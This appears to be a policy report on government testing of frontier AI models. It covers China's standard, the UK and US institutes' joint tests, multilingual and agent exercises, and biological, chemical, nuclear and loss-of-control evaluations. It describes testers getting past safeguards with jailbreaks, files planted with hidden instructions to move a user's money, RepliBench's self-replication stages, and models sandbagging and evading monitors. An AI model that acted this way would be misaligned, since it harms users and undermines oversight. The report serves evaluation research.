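The tests are only partly standardised, however, because each company writes its own questions and marking rules. A model tested on easy questions could score 97% while a safer model tested on hard ones scored 91%, so the scores cannot be used to rank the two. The 2025 standard also encourages companies to use risky questions to improve a model and then retest it, but its test method does not require them to exclude those questions from the final test. A model could therefore do well on familiar questions and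 badly on new ones. Companies must also update their question banks at least once a month, which keeps the questions current but makes old results harder to reproduce.

The more fundamental objection is to the test's purpose. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A model that accurately described a political scandal could lose marks for harming the national image. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that regulators still focused mainly on controlling content, and that leading Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. Several of the people Asia Society spoke to also said that American limits on computing power left those laboratories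 with less of it for testing.

The test covers more than censorship. Only eight of the 31 risks come under socialist core values, and even those include terrorism and obscenity. The others include discrimination, privacy and defamation, which also concern regulators elsewhere. But none of the five groups of risks covers what a model can do, so the test is a poor guide to severe risks. China could use the same format of fixed samples and pass marks to test a model's abilities in hacking or biology. TC260's six priorities for 2026 include the safety of AI agents and safeguards for models, but no test of whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons.

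## 2023 to 2025: government institutes begin testing models together

### From Bletchley Park to two institutes

China could make testing a condition of launching a chatbot, but Britain and the United States had no such law for frontier models, so their institutes depended on agreements with developers. The first was made at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Britain launched UK AISI at the summit, and the United States announced its institute (US AISI, which became CAISI in 2025) the same week.

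Neither institute could set a pass mark, delay a release or compel a developer to hand over a model. Britain had committed £100 million to the taskforce that became UK AISI, while Congress allowed US AISI up to $10 million for 2024. US AISI could, however, borrow specialists from other agencies. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for help with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for help with the biology tests.

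After Bletchley, UK AISI reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release. In August 2024, US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

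The institutes got access to a model for a limited period before its release. They tried out their tests on a separate set of practice tasks, checked the results for faults, and adjusted the prompts and software before running the full set. They then gave the developer their first findings before the release.

### How Inspect runs a test

UK AISI wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released it in 2024 as open source, so anyone can use or change it. A test in Inspect has five parts, which a hacking exercise called "capture the flag" illustrates well:

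1. **Task set.** Each task pairs an instruction with a correct answer. Here the instruction gives a web address and asks the model to find the "flag" at that address, and the correct answer is the flag itself, usually a random string of characters.
2. **Solver.** This is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. For a quiz, it may just send the question once. For a hacking task it runs a loop: it sends the model the instruction, a list of tools and a record of all the steps so far; the model proposes an action; the software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The loop ends when the model submits the flag or runs out of steps.
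3. **Tools.** These are the things the model can use, such as a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. They run inside a sealed-off virtual environment.
4. **Scorer.** This compares the model's submission with the correct answer. A flag either matches or does not, but an essay may need a second language model as marker.
5. **Log.** Inspect saves the prompts, replies, commands, settings and scores.

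Code must specify details that a written procedure can leave open, so a second team that runs the same code makes the same choices. If its score differs, the teams can compare their logs to find where the attempts diverged. US AISI adapted Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges from professional competitions, to run in Inspect. British, EU and Australian testers used that version in 2025.

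Laboratories that share code also share its mistakes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking task whose instructions misnamed a file. The error directly caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. Every laboratory using the same code would have had the same fault, and the agreement between their results would have made the score look more trustworthy than it was.

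### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes published their first joint test, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. They published a second, on OpenAI's o1, in December. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that both institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet before its release.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* explains that the institutes' joint testing consisted of separate but complementary tests. The Sonnet and o1 exercises both covered hacking, biology (where only US AISI published results), and software and AI development. The Sonnet exercise also covered safeguards. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and compared o1 with all four of those models.

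| Test | Sonnet, November | Best comparison model | o1, December | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking tasks (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving AI models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
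| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

A hacking score is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. On Cybench, each attempt ended after 100 messages. UK AISI defines an "apprentice" as someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. On the test of improving AI models, 0% is the performance of a simple starting solution and 100% is the best human result.

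Most of the gaps between models were within the margin of error. The clearest advance was on Cybench, where o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks and the next best model solved 14. o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them did.

UK AISI also had experts give Sonnet hints on tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it would need. On one apprentice-level task, Sonnet could not write a working attack even after an expert gave it the right strategy and an outline of the code.

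US AISI got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. UK AISI also routinely got past them, using a mix of public and private methods.

In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. They had spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, so a determined user might get better results from the model. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also reported that the early version they received often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers. They adjusted their prompts and software to compensate, but a version better at using tools might have scored higher.

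### One model, tested twice

Sonnet was also a comparison model in the December exercise, so the two reports provide an unplanned check on repeatability. The same model scored 36% on UK AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks in November and 46% in December. The November set had 14 tasks and the December set had 13. Five successes out of 14 and six out of 13 would round to those percentages, so the rise may reflect only one extra success.

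On the test of improving AI models, Sonnet's score fell from 57% in November to 49% in December, and the older models' scores fell further. In November, US AISI compared Sonnet on this test only with its predecessor and GPT-4o, and the better of the two scored 48%. In December, neither scored more than 30%, so Sonnet's lead grew from 9 points to about 19.

The rules had changed between the two tests. In November a model had 60 messages and could, in principle, work for up to ten hours. In December it had 100 messages but only two hours of running time for its tools, and it had to submit its work differently. Training an AI model takes time, so the shorter limit may explain much of the drop. Chance may also have contributed, since the test had only nine problems. A reader of only one report would have been misled about how precisely US AISI could measure progress.

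These two reports are now mainly of historical interest. UK AISI later pooled its results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across the tests it had run since November 2023. In 2026 it tested far more capable models. In the United States, new agreements with developers in May 2026 and classified testing under Executive Order 14409 have replaced the 2024 arrangements.

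### Three institutes run the same test

The best direct evidence of how far results differ between laboratories comes from a group of institutes that began working together in 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Before its first meeting, in San Francisco that November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. They chose easy ones because they wanted to study the process of testing. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, with some questions that the text does not answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these results:

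| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

All three institutes had asked the model to reason step by step on GSM8K and shown it eight worked examples, yet their scores differed by more than five points. They shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore and the United States, which had used the same eight examples, were 0.2 points apart. Britain remained 1.6 points below the United States, possibly because it had used different examples.

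On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. US AISI put more work into its instructions and got a score more than nine points higher than UK AISI's. Both scores are valid, but UK AISI's is closer to what a casual user would get, while US AISI's is closer to what the model can do for someone who makes an effort. If two governments had published these scores without the prompts, readers could have mistaken them for results on two different models.

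The exercise also tested two software platforms, because Singapore has its own alternative to Inspect, called Moonshot. US AISI alone ran another benchmark in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

### Ten languages and the problem of marking

The next exercise tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. It took place in February 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. Another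 model marked the answers, and people at the institutes then checked them.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was weakest.

The marking was less reliable than those averages suggest. The automatic marker disagreed with the human marker on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. At those rates, a laboratory that relied on automatic marking could report a difference between languages that came mainly from the marker.

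Human judgements of the answers depended on where they were made as well as on the language. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no reason under Canadian copyright law to refuse.

Australia and Japan ran their own tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether running the models on slightly different systems changed the results. Other members had less independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya marked and analysed the Swahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. In the next exercise, Kenya also wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

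### Testing agents

In July 2025 the Network published an exercise on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Britain, Singapore and Japan as the leaders of the exercise. Half of it covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and the other half covered hacking.

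In the first half, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each language. Some were harmful requests, and others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send someone the user's money. The better model passed 46% of the time on average and the other 23%. These rates are hard to interpret, because a model could fail either by doing harm or by refusing a harmless request. In Farsi, both models often failed to operate the translated tools, so they left harmful tasks half done. Canada's institute concluded that the models were less capable in Farsi, not safer, and expected them to become more dangerous in that language as they improved.

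The hacking half was the Network's most careful study of test settings. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Office ran it with Britain and Australia. They tested two openly available models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F, on the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier tasks from the Intercode benchmark. They agreed on a standard set-up, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and each institute then varied different settings.

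The choice of tasks affected the results most. In one set of runs on two hacking benchmarks, model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench. A claim that "the model solved 68% of hacking tasks" would therefore mean little without the benchmark's name.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from its lowest value to its highest cut model E's average score on Intercode by about 39%. Model F's score hardly changed, probably because its other settings already excluded unlikely words. Requiring every laboratory to use the same temperature would therefore have favoured one model over the other. Korea's institute found no significant effect when it varied the temperature in the fraud and leaks test.

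Doubling the **token limit** produced almost no extra successes for Model E on Cybench. The model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself. UK AISI later found that newer models benefited from a higher limit of 50 million tokens, so a limit that is high enough for one generation of models can lead testers to underestimate the next.

Changing the prompts and tools had no significant effect overall. When the testers removed the Python tool, for example, the models ran Python from the command line instead. Their scores fell only slightly, but model E used 13 times as many tokens on Intercode, and model F used 120 times as many. Reporting only the scores would have hidden this increase.

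Faults in the test environment, such as missing files or failed internet connections, occurred in 40% of model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of model E's. The scores may therefore understate what the two models could do, although better models might have worked around these faults.

Chance also had a large effect on individual tasks. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and model E had 39 such tasks. A single run would have recorded each of these tasks as a success or a failure. More attempts reduced the uncertainty, but there was little gain beyond about five. The fraud and leaks results, by contrast, came from one run per model and language.

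Seah and colleagues recommend trying out settings on a few tasks before the full test, setting the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and checking that every task can be solved. Following this advice makes a test fairer to each model, but two models may then need different settings. Laboratories can then reproduce each other's results only if they publish the settings for each model.

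### The Network since 2025

By January 2026 the Network had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as its American and British members had already done. In 2026 it published the full reports on the language and agent exercises and its guidance on automated evaluation. Members also work in pairs. For example, UK AISI published a joint statement with Germany on advanced AI safety and security in June 2026.

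### What voluntary access leaves to the companies

Critics of the voluntary arrangements object that they let a company decide whether to take part, which version of a model to hand over and how long before launch. In the o1 test, for example, the institutes received an early version without all of the planned safeguards. The missing safeguards were not a great drawback for measuring the model's abilities, since safeguards can hide them, but the problems with tools were. UK AISI said that it had too little time to estimate the upper limit of what o1 could do. Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this, but a company that wanted a reassuring result could get one by limiting the testers in the same ways.

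The institutes respond that they never meant their tests to be the only check. They called the findings preliminary and planned longer tests after release, which their agreements allowed. They also published results unwelcome to a company that had cooperated, including how easily they got past Sonnet's safeguards.

Testing after release is a reasonable remedy when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because it can still add safeguards or withdraw the model. It comes too late for a model like Llama, whose weights anyone can download and keep. It also does nothing about developers who refuse to take part before release. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service raised the same concern about the voluntary reviews under Executive Order 14409, which it said could leave gaps if major developers declined to join or the review period was too short to find the risks.

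## 2023 to 2026: tests for biological, chemical, nuclear and loss-of-control risks

Testers can measure hacking ability directly, by checking whether a model breaks into a practice computer. They can't let a volunteer finish a biological weapon to see whether a model helped, so they measure something safer, such as knowledge, written plans or work with a harmless virus. They disagree about how much these measurements reveal about the danger.

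| Hazard | Government testers | Main kinds of test | Results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | UK AISI; CAISSI, with other US agencies | Question sets, written protocols, red-teaming, studies of novices | Partly: overall scores, but not the most sensitive questions |
| Chemical | UK AISI; CAISSI, with a private company | Question sets, laboratory troubleshooting | Partly: overall scores |
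| Nuclear and radiological | US Department of Energy | Classified red-teaming and automated tests | No |
| Loss of control | UK AISI | Tasks for AI agents in closed environments | Partly: overall scores and some methods |

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its operators don't want and can't stop, such as copying itself onto other computers.

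*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes an approach similar to NIST's idea of marginal risk. It asks testers to identify which obstacle a model removes for an attacker and how much faster or more reliable it makes the attempt. Few of the tests below do this.

### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests are the quickest to run, because a computer can mark them in minutes. One widely used set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. They cover knowledge that is useful in ordinary research but could also help someone make a weapon.

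*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for CWM, a coding model from Meta, and three other models with downloadable weights. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest, with 86.4% in biology and 76.5% in chemistry, and CWM scored lowest, with 78.1% and 64.6%. The 95% margins of error were about ±2 percentage points in biology and more than ±4 in chemistry, which has a third as many questions.

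A low score is some reassurance, because a model that lacks basic knowledge is unlikely to be much help with harder work. Much of the knowledge tested is in textbooks, though, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous.

High scores have also become common. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information about models. Recent gains came mainly in the hardest tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real risks.

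UK AISI uses open-ended questions, so a model can't get the answer by elimination. It wrote more than 280 in biology and a similar number in chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. According to UK AISI, models first beat the biologists in early 2024. By 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology. Models improved more slowly in chemistry.

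### Troubleshooting and laboratory protocols

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical knowledge that experienced scientists use to find out why laboratory work has gone wrong. It has 322 questions, some of which include images. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer must select all the true ones and no false ones. On a question with only four statements, a random guess would be right about one time in 16.

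The test is hard for specialists too. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Scores on the full test have a 95% margin of error of up to about five points. The test measures how well a model can advise someone who has already described the problem clearly.

Results on UK AISI's troubleshooting questions were similar. A model first beat human experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested did. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44%. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts on questions with photographs, such as whether a dish is contaminated. Other language models marked the troubleshooting answers, and the institute says checking these automatic markers is still a major part of its work.

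The institute also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions that a laboratory follows. An automatic marker scores each protocol out of 10, and a score below 5 means that something essential is missing. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were valid, a step that few written tests include.

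Some developers of specialised AI tools for biology, such as programs that design molecules, withhold parts of these tools to prevent misuse. That protection fails if a general-purpose model can rebuild the missing parts. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a newer test of this ability, ReproBAIT, which the institute built with SecureBio. The institute's chemistry and biology team shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

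### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming can show what a determined person might get from a model, but early exercises often had no baseline for comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information that could be misused. The exercise had no group without chatbots, so it could not show whether a search engine would have done as well.

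The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, added a comparison group by randomly assigning 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time.

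RAND's result was reassuring about the models of summer 2023, but the exercise had so few teams that it could have detected only a large effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a larger OpenAI study with 100 participants. GPT-4 improved the accuracy of their answers slightly at most, and again the difference was not statistically significant.

Government red-teamers also test safeguards. UK AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request to the same model. By late 2025 it had found one for every system it tested. It also compared the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat the first using a publicly known method, and more than seven hours to defeat the second using a new method.

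That is clear progress in the area that companies defend most heavily. The institute found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of misuse. It also warned that getting a model to answer does not show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

### Novices on written tests

Controlled trials measure uplift directly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program, each did the coding tasks either with models or with only the internet.

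Overall, novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, roughly three and a half times as high. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 4.16 times as high with models, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
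| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not stated here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to experts, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues wanted novices to have ample time. Only ten people took the written tests, so the results also depend heavily on who they were.

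In one task, models made no clear difference. Novices scored 53% with models and 58% without them. Everyone had received the scientific paper describing the underlying method, so there was less for a model to add. Uplift therefore depends on what the comparison group already has. If an attacker can easily find the right paper, a trial that doesn't provide it will exaggerate the model's contribution.

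UK AISI found a similar effect when non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with models as for those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with models would have.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most informative public trial took place in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The non-profit Active Site ran it, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer. This one had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience.

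The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and did not have the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

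The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five without models (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models making success much less likely or more than doubling it.

Other measures favoured the model group. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner on average, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

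Hong and colleagues then combined the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

Completion rates were lower than the researchers and most forecasters had expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the results. Hong and colleagues report these forecasts as 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting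 a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Why the laboratory gains were smaller

One reason is that benchmark questions come from experts, who know which details matter and what to call them. A novice whose cells are dying may not notice the important symptom or recognise a bad answer. Even on written tests, novices often failed to get the models' best answers. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

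Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, practical skill that people usually learn by watching and doing. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to handle a dish without contaminating it, which is hard to explain in text.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded.

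This changes the estimate of how difficult the hands-on part was. Twelve successes out of 56 is 21%, but 12 out of 29 is 41%. Much of the failure came from choices that a better model could have corrected at a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled poorly written questions better. They suggest a new trial could find more uplift, though the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

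Researchers disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying on this protection too heavily, because some forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. In the trial, more than half of the internet group learned cell culture without a teacher or a model, which supports part of the paper's argument. However, novices rarely completed a longer sequence of tasks in eight weeks.

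UK AISI says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The public summary gives no sample size or comparison group for this finding. More motivated novices may both use the model more and succeed more often, so the pattern does not prove that the model caused their success.

These trials can't keep up with new models. Active Site published its results six months after the laboratory work ended, and by then developers had released stronger models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by a researcher who worked on the trial, recommends a separate series of trials, ideally every six months, to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. It says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such work,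 rather than cost. Until such a series exists, a government deciding about a new model has to rely mainly on written tests.

Most trials also study novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A GovAI publication recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts now.

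### DualChem and the tests for chemistry

CAISSI's main public contribution on chemistry is DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI built with CAISSI and released on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

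Earlier chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. DualChem uses realistic questions that either a legitimate chemist or someone planning harm might ask. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the 95% margin of error on the top score is nearly four percentage points either way.

The benchmark also tests judgement. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's potential for misuse was, and they answered most questions that they recognised as potentially dangerous. Answering is not always a mistake, since many of these questions have innocent uses. Worryingly, though, models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected that they would be.

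Scale presents DualChem as a way to learn how much a model could help a novice. But the published scores measure how accurately models answer, and FedScoop describes no comparison with people working without a model. A model that scores 67% could help a novice a lot if the answers are hard to find elsewhere, or very little if they are in a standard textbook.

The project came from a research agreement announced in February 2025. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and facilities but not money, so Scale was a partner rather than an ordinary paid contractor. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the company brought the capacity to build good tests and the government brought its knowledge of the risks. He added that the government must interpret the results and make the policy decisions.

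This is a practical way for a small centre to get a large, private set of questions written, but it means a company with commercial interests in AI holds the answers to a test the government may use. Scale also builds evaluation systems for private customers, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale in June 2025. None of this shows that DualChem favours anyone, but CAISSI could reduce the concern by controlling access to the questions, running the test itself and having independent chemists check a sample of the marks.

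### Nuclear and radiological tests

Much of the biology that worries governments is in published journals, but American law keeps important information about nuclear weapon design secret. A tester without a security clearance may not know whether a model's answer is right. Publishing the graded answers would also be dangerous, because marking one correct would confirm a secret. The Energy Department therefore runs these tests out of public view.

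The US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Anthropic's models in 2024. The two have not published detailed results, but in August 2025 Anthropic announced one product of the work, a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic built it with the NNSA and the department's national laboratories. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests and had started using the classifier on conversations with Claude. The accuracy figure does not show how much Claude knows about building a weapon.

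A controlled study published by Amazon (Gupta et al.) divided 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some wrote attack plans with a model that Amazon had not yet released, others with ordinary internet access, and the rest first without the model and then with it. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

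Amazon set its main criterion in advance. A gain counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and present both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Experts rated the instruction in 26% of the nuclear plans and 69% of the chemical plans made with the model as expert-level or better, but neither scenario showed material uplift. Expert-level instruction is therefore weak evidence of uplift without a comparison with people who don't have the model.

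The nuclear scenario involved obtaining and smuggling nuclear material, so it could not show whether the model would help someone design a bomb. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts estimated whether they would work. After the study, Amazon changed the model's training and its content filter, and says the model no longer met the criteria in a repeat test. Amazon had a commercial interest in that result, but its written criteria are easier for other testers to adopt than the Energy Department's secret ones.

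### Loss of control

Loss-of-control tests measure the abilities a system would need to escape human supervision, but not whether it would try. UK AISI has published the most detailed government results, mainly on self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers.

The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark for self-replication, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations, and the institute tracked 11 of them over time. The evaluations cover four stages of self-replication: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping the copy running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%.

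To replicate, a system would have to complete the whole sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. In the tests, models were better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing copies and keeping them running. The results, now more than a year old, came from simplified tasks, and the institute considered success in real conditions unlikely at the time.

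UK AISI also measures how well models work without supervision. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. This ability is commercially valuable, so a rising score doesn't by itself indicate danger, but a model that can't finish long tasks is unlikely to escape its operators' control. The institute also tests models on simplified AI research tasks, because a system that could speed up its own development might leave people less time to respond.

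A model could defeat all these tests by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI found that some models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to evade automatic monitors. By late 2025 it had not detected a model sandbagging during a test without being told to.

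## 2023 to 2026: screening of DNA orders as a condition of research funding

A language model can explain how to make a pathogen, and a specialised biological AI tool can design a new protein, but both produce only information. To turn a design into something physical, a user usually needs DNA or RNA with the right sequence. Laboratories order these molecules, called nucleic acids, from companies that make them to specification, or make them in-house on a benchtop synthesiser. AI policy came to include DNA suppliers because a check at this stage works whichever model gave the advice, even if the model's own safeguards have failed.

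The concern is older than today's AI. Scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and private companies were developing screening software by the mid-2000s, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The American government issued its first guidance in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice". Many but not all suppliers followed it. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), by ARI, an advocacy group that favours mandatory screening, cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened.

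### How a supplier screens an order

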